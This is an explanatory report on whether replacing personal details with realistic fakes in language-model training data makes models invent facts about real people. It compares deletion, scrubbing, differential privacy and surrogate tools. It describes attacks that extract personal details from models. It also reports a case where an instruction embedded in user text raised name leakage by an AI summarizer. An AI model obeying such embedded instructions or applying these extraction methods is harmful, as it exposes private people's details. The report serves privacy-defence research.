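# Does replacing real personal details with fake ones in training data make language models invent facts about real people?

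## What does it mean to replace personal details in training data?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from an enormous body of existing text, much of it from the web. That text is full of personal details, meaning facts tied to an identifiable person, such as a name, birth date, address, employer or criminal record. Models sometimes reproduce these details, so developers look for ways to prevent this. Some delete the text that contains them, some blank out the details, and some change the training procedure. Others replace the details with realistic fake ones, a method called pseudonymization. The text still reads naturally, but the model trains on many specific false statements about people. It is plausible that such a model will then state false things about real people. Whether it does depends on which details developers replace, what they replace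 them with, and how training text affects the model's answers.

### How a detail gets into a model and out again

Given some words, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the example "so long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write, the program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

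Training sets the probabilities. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each word in billions of words of general text from the words before it. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct word more probable. "Learning" means this adjustment. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller stage that shapes how the model answers, for instance by training it on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions with suitable responses. A model can answer some questions even before fine-tuning, because answers tend to follow questions in ordinary text. For example, "Charles" is a probable next word after "Who wrote The Origin of Species?"

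Likewise, if a private person's birth date follows her name in the training text, training makes that date more probable after her name. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that training data may incidentally include personal information, but that the weights hold no copies of the text. A model can still reproduce a string exactly without a copy if each piece of the string is the most probable one after the text before it.

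Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a specific item from its training text. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured it in Pythia, a family of small open models whose training text is public. They took 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from that text, gave the model up to 80 tokens preceding each one, and had it always choose the most probable next token. The largest model they tested reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, and the smallest 2.7%. The models reproduced email addresses far more often than phone numbers.

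Models may be guessing some of the personal details they reproduce rather than remembering them. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested multilingual models in 32 languages and found that correct completions came almost entirely from prompts that already contained most of the answer. For example, a person's name often forms part of their email address, and a fax number may differ from the phone number by a single digit. In the largest model they tested, the overlap between prompt and email address averaged 90% when the model got the address right and 50% when it did not. When there was little overlap, the success rate fell to near zero. They also distinguish between recovering details from the exact preceding text, from a person's name, and from a generic request, such as one for a list of phone numbers. Recovery from a name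 is most relevant to questions about people. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) adds the condition that a reproduced training sequence counts as memorized only if the model generates it with a probability high enough to indicate memorization.

A model that guesses email addresses from a pattern, such as first name, dot, last name at the employer's domain, will be right about some people and wrong about others. The wrong guesses are examples of fabrication, which is when a model states something false about a real person as if it were fact. Fabrication is a type of hallucination, the field's term for false statements that a model presents as fact on any subject.

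### One record under each treatment

Suppose the training text contains a short record about a woman named Orla Tennick. She is invented, but in this example she is a real person and the raw record is true.

| Treatment | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| None (raw text) | Orla Tennick, born on 14 March 1981, lives in Westmere and works for Dunmore Freight. In 2009 a court convicted her of fraud. |
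| Deletion | Nothing |
| Scrubbing | [NAME], born on [DATE], lives in [TOWN] and works for [EMPLOYER]. In [YEAR] a court convicted her of [OFFENCE]. |
| Pseudonymization, name only | Greta Hollin, born on 14 March 1981, lives in Westmere and works for Dunmore Freight. In 2009 a court convicted her of fraud. |
| Pseudonymization, details only | Orla Tennick, born on 2 October 1976, lives in Carrow and works for Pell Insurance. In 2013 a court convicted her of arson. |
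| Pseudonymization, name and details | Greta Hollin, born on 2 October 1976, lives in Carrow and works for Pell Insurance. In 2013 a court convicted her of arson. |

Deletion removes whole sentences, documents or records about people. Scrubbing, or masking, replaces personal details with visible placeholders. Developers can combine deletion and masking. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* describes removing duplicate content and then masking personal information with a purpose-built tool. Pseudonymization replaces personal details with realistic fakes, called surrogates. *Current State in Privacy-Preserving Text Preprocessing for Domain-Agnostic NLP* (Sinha, Saha and Saha, 2025) illustrates the difference with a sentence about John, an engineer at Microsoft in California. Masking changes his name to PERSON_1 and his employer to ORGANIZATION_1, while pseudonymization changes his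 name to Mike, his employer to Apple and his location to New York.

In this report, "pseudonymisation" means only replacing real personal details with realistic fake ones, whether or not anyone keeps a key linking the fakes to the originals. The term has a different sense in European law. The EDPB (2025), the European Union's data-protection board, counts pseudonymised data as still personal if additional information could link it to someone.

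Differential privacy changes the training method and leaves Tennick's record in the training text word for word. It provably limits how much any one example can change the model, typically by capping each example's influence during training and adding random noise.

Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge of chosen data or a chosen person. *SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a survey of privacy methods, describes a version that trains the model further on randomly chosen wrong labels for the sensitive item, which amounts to pseudonymization after training.

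### Which fakes, and what they could teach

The methods in the last three rows of the table put different people at risk. Name replacement changes the name but leaves the other details true, so it attaches Tennick's fraud conviction to the name Greta Hollin. The false statement is about no one unless a real Greta Hollin exists. In that case, called a name collision, the training text describes her as a convicted fraudster. Name replacement also protects Tennick only weakly, because her birth date, town and employer can still identify her.

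Developers can screen out some collisions. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026), a study of how to stop fine-tuned models from leaking private data, redraws a surrogate if any of its words of three or more characters also occurs among the personal details in the training data, up to a limit of 50 redraws. After this process, 1,877 realistic values still shared a word with a real detail, and most of the shared words were common ones such as state names and email domains. The filter compares surrogates only with the training data, so the name Greta Hollin would pass even if it belonged to a real person who doesn't appear there.

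Detail replacement keeps the real name and changes the facts attached to it. In the example record, it produces the false statement that Orla Tennick, a real woman, is a convicted arsonist. Few developers would choose this, but it can happen by accident because software that looks for names always misses some. The blog post *Deleting vs Replacing Names* gives the hypothetical example of a doctor's note in which the software has removed a patient's name but missed that of his wife, Margaret. If the software leaves blanks, the missed name is obvious, but if it inserts realistic fakes, a reader cannot tell whether "Margaret" is fake or a real name the software missed, which the post considers an advantage of using fakes. Missed names also affect a model trained on the text. If the software changes Tennick's birth date and town but misses her name, the model is trained on her real name alongside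 false details.

Existing tools mostly do not go as far as inventing an offence. *SHIELD* (2026), a collection of real clinical notes, replaces names, identification numbers, phone numbers and locations, and shifts all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90. A forward shift of 40 days would turn Tennick's birthday into 23 April 1981. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, replaces names, contact details and account numbers by default and leaves dates alone. Neither lists anything like an offence among its changes. With tools like these, a conviction would normally stay in the text under a new name, so the most damaging false statement would come from a name collision.

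When a tool changes both the name and the details, the record no longer contains any statement about Tennick. The new name can still happen to belong to another real person. The only other danger is indirect: the model could pick up a general habit from text of this kind.

Methods also differ in how often they change the fake value. With consistent surrogates, a real value always gets the same fake one. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) does this by caching each surrogate and reusing it across the whole body of text. With fresh surrogates, each document or mention gets a new fake value. *CuratorKIT* is in between, giving a person one fake name within a sample and a different one in the next so that nobody can link the samples.

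Suppose fifty documents mention Tennick's birthday, and a tool changes the date but misses her name. Consistent replacement puts the same fake date, 2 October 1976, in all fifty documents, and a model trained on them should put nearly all its probability on that date. Fresh replacement picks a new fake date for each document, so the model should spread its probability over up to fifty dates, with about a fiftieth on each. It then has strong evidence that her name goes with an exact date, but little evidence for any particular date.

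Using a new fake name in each document turns fifty documents about one woman into documents about fifty women, each of whom appears once. That raises the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose subject matter, such as one person's birthday, comes up only once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) links this rate mathematically to how often a model invents answers.

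Finally, a surrogate can look real or look like a code. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* by default rewrites each value character by character into a pseudo-word, so that Tennick might become something like "Isku Vorreph". None of these surrogates shared a word with a real detail. Pseudo-words also mark the text as altered, and a model could in principle learn to treat such text differently. *CuratorKIT* argues that realistic names are better because a placeholder like [PERSON] corrupts a document's structure and worsens the questions and answers generated from it. Realistic surrogates keep the text useful and make it harder for a human reader to spot real names that were missed, but they also give the model no sign that the details are fake.

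### Two senses of "confident"

A "confident falsehood" can mean a false answer given in an assertive tone, without phrases like "I think" or "I might be mistaken". It can also mean a false answer to which the model assigns a high probability, so that it would give the same answer if asked again. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) build on this distinction in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, and propose reserving the word "hallucination" for errors that a model delivers without suitable qualification.

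A language model can state an answer as fact without giving it a high probability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong. It stated each date without hedging, although its probability was clearly not concentrated on any one of them.

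Simply asking a model how sure it is isn't reliable either. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 30 open models rate their own confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probabilities behind the answers. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135, where 1 would be perfect. A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% should be correct. Instruction-tuned models were less well calibrated than their untuned counterparts, with an average gap between stated confidence and accuracy of 0.29 against 0.19.

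If all fifty of Tennick's documents contain the same fake birth date, a model trained on them could state that date assertively and repeat it whenever it is asked. If each document contains a different fake date, the model could still sound assertive but give different answers. A user would get a false birth date in either case, but asking several times would expose the problem only in the second.

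### The suspected chain

The suspicion that fake details teach invention breaks down into three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The model learns the fakes, so that surrogate details become probable continuations.
2. It learns from them that a question about a person's details always gets a specific answer.
3. It carries this habit over to real people about whom it has learnt little or nothing.

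If a real name appears beside fake details, or a fake name belongs to a real person, a model only has to learn the fake information to produce a false statement about a real person. If both the name and the details are fake and the name doesn't match a real person's, harm to real people requires all three steps.

Models can plausibly learn fake details, since Kalai and colleagues note that models reproduce errors in their training data. There would be good evidence for this if a model trained on Greta Hollin's record gave her surrogate birth date more often than a model that never trained on it. The prompt must not hint at the answer, given what Luo and colleagues found about overlap. Evidence against this step would be that surrogates came out no more often than chance, or that true statements elsewhere in the training text regularly outweighed them.

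The habit of always answering is harder to blame on fake details, because true text teaches it too. Real biographies also give exact birth dates and almost never say that the date is unknown. Fine-tuning can also encourage the habit. In one example from Jurafsky and Martin, the preferred response to "What is malaria?" explains the disease, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." Yona and colleagues offer a reason why fake details might make the habit worse. They argue that training a model to answer when it lacks the knowledge causes false confidence, and that training it to say "I don't know" about something it has learnt causes false uncertainty. A fake detail agrees with nothing else in the training text, so a model never has prior knowledge to support it. But a private person's true birth date has no support either if it occurs only once.

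The right comparison is between two models trained on the same text, one with the true details and one with fake ones. Both should then be asked about people who appear in neither version. If the model trained on fake details gives specific answers more often, and says "I don't know" or declines to answer less often, that supports the claim that fake details lead models to invent facts. Equal rates would suggest that the tendency to invent facts comes from training on biographical text in general.

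If replacing personal details makes a model invent facts about real people, the model should make more false statements about people whose own records nobody altered, especially those rarely mentioned in the training text. The claim would be weaker if the errors occurred only with the invented names or with questions worded like the altered documents. Finished products are a poor test. OpenAI trains its models to avoid responding to requests for private information, so a chatbot may decline a question about Orla Tennick regardless of how its pretraining text affected the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.

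## How well do deletion, scrubbing and differential privacy prevent memorization?

Deletion, scrubbing and differential privacy are meant to keep a person's details out of a model's answers without replacing them with false ones, but none of them works completely. They also leave the model with less information about the person, and a model that has never learned Orla Tennick's birth date may still give one when asked. A useful test would therefore measure both how many real details the model still reveals and what it says in place of the others.

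### Deletion can expose other people

A model cannot memorize Tennick's record if the developer deletes every copy of it before training. Finding every copy is hard, and the model also doesn't learn anything else those documents contained. If the model has already been trained, the developer has to delete the documents and train it again, which is expensive.

Deleting some people's details can also make other people's easier to extract. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) tested this with email addresses in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They inserted real addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a failed company's email, into Wikipedia text, using each address exactly once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older open model, on this text, then gave it 25,000 short prompts of ordinary web text. An address counted as extracted if it appeared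 in the next 256 tokens the model generated.

The researchers then removed every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining text and repeated the same prompts. The new model no longer produced the removed addresses, but it produced others that had not appeared before. The prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of removal and retraining. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether this was chance variation between training runs, the researchers trained five more models on the full data. The models trained after a removal revealed more new addresses than these did in every comparison.

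The first model was already close to producing the newly exposed addresses. They had low perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), similar to the addresses it did produce.

Adding people had a larger effect. Borkar and colleagues built ten training sets, starting with a tenth of the addresses and adding another tenth each time. They extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of them and 283 from the model trained on all of them. Addresses already in the data became easier to extract in 41 of 45 comparisons, in one case by a factor of more than seven.

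Shared fragments of names explain much of this. The model did not output some email addresses soon after training on them, but did after training on other text containing part of the same name. The researchers found 177 such addresses. When they removed the overlapping text and retrained, the model output only 10 of them. Email addresses are unusually prone to this because people build them from common names. Birth dates have less text in common with each other, so deleting one person's date may have less effect on whether the model outputs another's.

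### Scrubbing misses names and leaves context

Scrubbing can only remove the details that software finds. The usual tool is named-entity recognition, which labels words that refer to people, places, organizations, dates and so on. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) ran two such detectors over every sentence, looking for 21 types of detail, and replaced each match with a generic placeholder. They cite earlier work on clinical records in which a detector found 97% of names and 80% of care-unit numbers. At 97%, a detector would miss about three in every hundred mentions of Tennick's name.

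Scrubbing tools can miss some people's names much more easily than others. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 real names, such as Italys and Versache, that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put each name into two-sentence texts where it could refer to either a person or a thing, and compared the results with those for 200 common American first names.

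| Detector | Common names found | Ambiguous names found | Mineral-like names found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 86% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 72% | 12% |
| Flair (conventional detector) | 97% | 83% | 41% |
| PrivateAI (commercial tool) | 99.5% | 72% | 18% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, found 87% of the ambiguous names, but 4.5% of the names it reported were not the real ones. Most detectors also recognized at least a tenth of the ambiguous names in some texts but missed them in others. A scrubber that relied on such a detector could blank a person's name in one document and leave it in the next.

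This test is deliberately hard. Human volunteers recognized only about two-thirds of a sample of the ambiguous names. Newer models generally did better than older ones. Detectors should miss fewer names in ordinary text, but people with unusual names will still get less protection.

Instructions inside the text also cause models to miss names. Pham and colleagues tested Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to summarize conversations with its Claude models without revealing who took part. When the user's message included a request to keep the name intact "even if it looks like a typo", the share of summaries that leaked an ambiguous name rose from 3.9% to 18.2%.

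Even perfect detection would leave clues in the surrounding text. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used a model to write 822 interview transcripts based on public information about real people, leaving out names and other direct identifiers. It then asked language models, most of them with web search, to name the person. The five strongest setups got 47% to 48% right. The researchers then masked all named entities in a sample of the transcripts that models had identified, and at least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of them. Plausible false details halved the models' average accuracy, although several models dismissed the contradictions as transcription noise.

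Three open models named 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web. They could match a nameless description to a person they had learned about in training, so removing a name from one document does not necessarily stop a model from connecting it to other documents about the same person. The people in this test had all taken part in public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. Someone like Tennick, with few public traces, would be harder to identify.

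### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits the influence of one piece of text at a time, and the developer chooses the size of that piece, called the protected unit. It could be a sentence, a fixed number of tokens or everything one user has written. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ by one unit. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

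Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding Tennick's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε is epsilon. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The factor is about 7.4 at ε = 2 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, a common setting in experiments. The term δ allows for a tiny chance that the limit fails. The limit also covers anything computed from the finished model, including its answers.

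Suppose Tennick's birthday, 14 March, appears in one protected unit. When asked for the day and month, a model trained without that unit would answer correctly with a probability of 1/365. With ε = 2, including the unit can raise that probability to at most e²/365, or about 2%. These probabilities cover both the randomness in training and the random choice of words in the answer. If two units contain the birthday, the limit rises to e⁴/365, or about 15%. With three or more, the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer limits the probability.

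A model trained at ε = 2 therefore cannot learn a birthday that appears in only one unit. When asked for it, the model has to guess or decline to answer, and differential privacy doesn't encourage either. If a developer had replaced Tennick's birthday with a fake one in that unit, the model could not learn the fake date either.

The usual training algorithm, DP-SGD, changes how the model's weights adjust to each batch of examples:

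1. For each example separately, the program computes a gradient, which is the direction and size of the weight change that would make that example's text more probable.
2. It clips the gradients, shrinking any that exceed a fixed size.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise in proportion to that fixed size.
4. It adjusts the weights using the noisy total.

Clipping limits how far any one example can move the weights, and the noise hides the movement that remains. The developer can calculate ε from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the batch sampling method. The model can still learn patterns that many examples share, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same size. Private training therefore works best with very large batches.

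Lukas and colleagues point out that this guarantee falls short of what most people want from privacy. Differential privacy hides whether any one record was in the training set, which protects the person who contributed it, but the person it describes may appear in many other records. If several colleagues mention in their emails that Jane Doe has cancer, the model can learn her diagnosis even though no single email has much influence on the model.

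### What still leaks after fine-tuning

In 2023, Lukas and colleagues made an early comparison of scrubbing and differential privacy. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on European human-rights cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers, then ran three attacks to recover people's names.

In the extraction attack, the attacker knows nothing about the training text and simply generates about four million tokens from the model. In reconstruction, the attacker has a training sentence with the name blanked out and uses the model to fill it in. In inference, the attacker also has a list of 100 candidate names that includes the right one. A separate test measured how well an attacker could tell whether a given sentence was in the training text, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the court cases with GPT-2 Large:

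| Measure | No protection | Differential privacy (ε = 8) | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Names reconstructed | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Names inferred from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Detecting training sentences | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity on new text (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Scrubbing stopped nearly all the name leaks, while differential privacy still allowed some. However, differential privacy kept the training sentences from being recognized, which scrubbing did not. Each method made the model considerably worse at predicting text, but using both reduced its accuracy no more than scrubbing alone.

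The zeros for scrubbing probably understate leakage. The researchers used automatic detectors both to scrub the text and to count leaks, so a name the detectors missed could stay in the training data without showing up in the results. They describe their figures as a lower bound on leakage.

As the birthday example suggests, a name that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often. Names that occurred only once sometimes leaked from the unprotected models but never from the models trained with differential privacy. The formal guarantee at ε = 8 would allow far more leakage than was measured.

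Measured protection also varies at the same ε. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia with differential privacy and tested how well an attacker could recognize the fine-tuning examples. At ε = 8, the attack scored 0.78 on average when the fine-tuning text resembled the pretraining text and 0.73 when it did not. They conclude that similarity raises the risk even if no text appears in both sets. But the effect depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. With prefix tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters, the attack scored 0.90 on similar text and 0.63 on dissimilar text. When only the model's last layer was trained, it scored lower on similar text (0.70) than on dissimilar text (0.87).

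*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) compared four protections on newer models: differential privacy, an unlearning method, a variant of that method that runs during fine-tuning, and preference training, which rewards the model for choosing a masked text over the same text with real details. One dataset contained 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. The models' task was to write follow-up plans, which didn't require anyone's name.

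To test for memorization, the researchers gave each model the 50 tokens before a name plus the name's first letter. Over several training runs, a one-billion-parameter Llama model completed an average of 46 names correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 27 with differential privacy, 29 with unlearning and 31 with preference training. Differential privacy lowered the score on the follow-up plans only slightly, from 0.719 to 0.701. The method that ran during fine-tuning increased memorization in the one run reported, with 6,841 correct completions against 91 for ordinary fine-tuning.

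The ranking changed with an eight-billion-parameter model. In single runs, ordinary fine-tuning produced 48 correct completions, differential privacy 50 and preference training 3. Results from a small model therefore don't reliably predict which protection will work best in a larger one.

Szep and colleagues also counted how often a model produced any name from the hospital records, right or wrong. Without the first-letter hint, the ordinarily fine-tuned small model gave the right name only 0.8 times on average, but it gave some name from the records 1,562 times. Differential privacy cut that to 327. Most of these completions put one person's name into another person's medical record, so a reader who took them as fact would believe something false about a real person.

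Memorization explains only part of this. Before any fine-tuning, the same Llama model produced names from the records 1,940 times, presumably because many of them are common German names. Similarly, on a synthetic set of financial documents, the original model completed 3,402 names correctly, compared with 3,601 after fine-tuning. Correct answers are often guesses rather than memorized text, as Luo and colleagues found with email addresses.

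*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes an attack that compares a model's probability for each possible birth date after a prompt about a particular person with its probability after a generic prompt such as "The date of birth is". This ranks dates that are probable only for that person above dates that are probable for anyone. On models fine-tuned with medical and legal conversations, the attack recovered more real details than standard attacks did. Knowing a little about the person, such as their symptoms or legal dispute, helped substantially. Older attacks probably understate how much a determined attacker can recover.

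### VaultGemma and private pretraining

Private fine-tuning does not protect anything the model memorized in pretraining. To address this, Google pretrained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, entirely with differential privacy. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report using the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier Gemma model, in batches of about 518,000 examples. The privacy guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2 and δ about one in ten billion.

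The program splits long documents across several sequences and packs short ones together, so a sequence doesn't correspond to one document, let alone one person. It also repeats documents from some sources, up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. If Tennick's record came from one of those sources, the copies of a single document alone would remove any useful limit on her birthday. For most sources, the program used each document fewer than three times, so the limits of 2% and 15% would apply if no other document stated the date.

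Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain informally that if a fact occurs in a single training sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally provide it.

Google tested for memorization by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50 exactly or almost exactly. It detected no memorization in VaultGemma, but some in every ordinary Gemma model. This is good evidence about copied passages, but weaker evidence about personal details. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that in a similar test, none of the passages memorized by Google's ordinary models contained personal information. This kind of test would also miss a model that gave Tennick's correct birthday in a differently worded sentence.

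The largest loss was in factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, against 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On SIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, VaultGemma scored 46.2% and Gemma 3 scored 49.3%. The gap is smaller on SIQA partly because the test is multiple-choice, so a model can do fairly well by guessing. But a large loss of factual recall is also expected from a training method that prevents a model from learning rarely stated facts. Sinha and McKenna liken VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

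Google's more recent work is on fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) presents a method for privately adapting Gemma models to a company's own data, using the software library behind VaultGemma.

### Private training and invented facts

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained with differential privacy leave out facts they could not learn or make something up. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that did not exist when GPT-J was pretrained. They then gave the model the titles of those articles and had it write the text. A second model split the text into individual claims and checked each one against the original article.

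| Version of GPT-J | Supported claims, AI articles | Supported claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned only on other Wikipedia articles | 30.3% | 52.6% |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9% | 52.1% |

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that private training increases hallucination, because the private models wrote false statements instead of leaving out what they had failed to learn. The private models did hallucinate more than models with ordinary fine-tuning, but the last two rows show that models that had never seen the articles did about as badly. Private training seems to have prevented the model from learning the new facts, and GPT-J invents things about unfamiliar subjects even without private training. These results give little reason to think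 that differential privacy itself creates a tendency to invent facts.

The automatic check treats a true claim as unsupported if the original article doesn't mention it, so the researchers also had graduate students judge claims from 30 of the AI-written articles. The students' average accuracy ratings were 0.51 for the ordinary model and 0.43 for the private one where both had done fairly well on the automatic check, and 0.18 and 0.17 where both had done badly. Private fine-tuning did not significantly affect what the model wrote about subjects it had already learned in pretraining.

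Pretraining with differential privacy had a larger effect. On the science articles, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.3% for a larger Gemma 2 model trained on the same data without it. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, even though its training ended before the articles were written.

Ramesh and colleagues found that private models tended to repeat the same false claims when they wrote about a subject several times, even though the noise in private training spreads a model's probability over more possible words, some of them wrong, which might be expected to make false answers vary. Asking a private model for Tennick's birthday more than once may therefore not expose a wrong answer.

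These tests required the models to write whole articles, mostly about technologies and scientific topics rather than private people. The researchers did not try training the models to express uncertainty or decline. The results support the idea that a model lacking the facts will invent them when it has to write something. They don't show how often a private model would decline a direct question about Tennick.

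Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a fact must recur before a model trained with differential privacy learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, going through the data 15 times. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in all. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even at that rate. The threshold depends on the size of the training run, and VaultGemma, which was trained with very large batches, learned some facts at ε = 2. Even so, it would have had far more chances to learn a celebrity's birthday than the birthday of someone who appears in a handful of documents.

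## How are fake details made, and where are they used?

To pseudonymize a text, a program has to find the personal details, replace each one with a fake of the same type, and decide how long to keep using the same fake for the same person. Ideally it would also check whether a fake name belongs to someone real. These steps determine which false statements end up in the training text and whom they could harm.

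### From a detected name to a fake one

CuratorKIT, the data-preparation toolkit, for example, finds personal details with a named-entity recognizer and Presidio, an open-source detector from Microsoft (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Presidio gives each match a confidence score, and the toolkit replaces matches that reach a threshold set by the developer. A low threshold catches more names but also replaces more words that aren't names.

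The fake details come from Faker, a free software library that generates realistic names, phone numbers, account numbers and similar values. An optional setting for clinical and legal text also replaces dates, locations and medical licence numbers. With that setting on, details can be replaced by accident when a name is missed.

The Faker library builds its fake names from real ones. Its US lists come from Social Security tables of given names and Census counts of surnames, according to *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), which describes a method for disguising personal details in chatbot prompts. *Comparing Rule-based, Feature-based and Deep Neural Methods for De-identification* (2020), a study using Dutch medical records, similarly drew fake names from a list of the 10,000 most common family and given names. Combining common names will often produce the name of a living person.

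Some methods build fake details from real ones in the training data. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) makes a fake email address by keeping one part of the real address (the first name, last name or domain) and choosing the other parts at random. In its example, Suzanne Adams's address becomes an address for Suzanne Watterberg at a different provider. The names come from other addresses in the same dataset, so a fake address could be someone's real one.

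Next, the program needs a rule for repeated mentions. For each sample, CuratorKIT starts a new table of real values and their fakes. A sample can be just part of a document, because the toolkit can split long PDFs into passages of, for example, 512 tokens. A person mentioned throughout a contract could then get a new name every page or so, which raises the singleton rate. The table also matches exact strings, so "Orla Tennick" and "Tennick" could get unrelated fakes and look like two people within one passage.

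Other programs preserve more of the connections in a text. The one in *De-Identification of French Unstructured Clinical Notes for Machine Learning Tasks* (2022) stores surnames separately for each file. If it has already changed Orla Tennick to Greta Hollin, it gives her brother a new first name and the surname Hollin. The software in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, detects when a page gives the same birth date in two formats and writes the same fake date in both.

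The scanned documents are also a real case of detail replacement. The software changes birth dates, home addresses, marital status and numbers of children, but annotators did not mark names systematically, so many pages may show a real name beside a fake birth date and number of children. A model that learned to read from these pages would be exposed to false statements about real people, although the collection consists of images and is not a typical source of text for language models.

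### Checking for real people

Some programs check for collisions, but only between their own fakes. *SurrogateShield* (2026), another tool for disguising prompts, keeps a list of the fakes it has used so that no two people in a session get the same one. After 50 repeats, it adds four random characters to make the value unique. One of its sample names, Ashley Wise, would pass this check no matter how many real people have that name. The description of CuratorKIT mentions no collision check.

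Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* that any method that uses realistic fakes can accidentally match real people. Their program for clinical notes puts a notice at the top of each file saying that any such match is unintentional. The notice may help if someone complains, but a model trained on the file still learns from the name and the medical details that follow it.

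A complete check that fake names don't match real people would need a list of everyone alive. A false record is more dangerous when only one living person has the name, because it identifies that person. Drawing fake names from common ones makes matches more frequent but less harmful, since a false record about "John Smith" could refer to thousands of people and so identifies none of them.

CuratorKIT creates a further problem for fine-tuning data because it replaces names before a language model writes questions and answers based on the text. A later check for hallucinations compares each answer with the source passage, which already contains the fake names. The check can catch facts that the language model invented, but not false ones that the pseudonymizer introduced. If the passage says that a court convicted Greta Hollin of fraud, the check should accept "Greta Hollin" as the answer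 to a question about who was convicted.

### Hiding missed names among fakes

The argument that realistic fakes protect privacy by hiding the real names a detector misses comes from work on medical records. Carrell, Malin and colleagues tested it in a small pilot in *Hiding in plain sight* (2013). Three readers searched 81 clinical notes for real details the detector had missed, and the fakes concealed about 90% of those details.

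The method did less well in a tougher test. In *Resilience of clinical text de-identified with "hiding in plain sight"* (Carrell, Malin and colleagues, 2020), four readers searched 200 documents aggressively for real details the software had missed. On average, they found 27% of the missed details and 23% of the missed patient names. Only 37% of the details they identified as real were real. Software is better at this than people. Osborne and colleagues cite a machine-learning attack that could expose two-thirds of the missed details.

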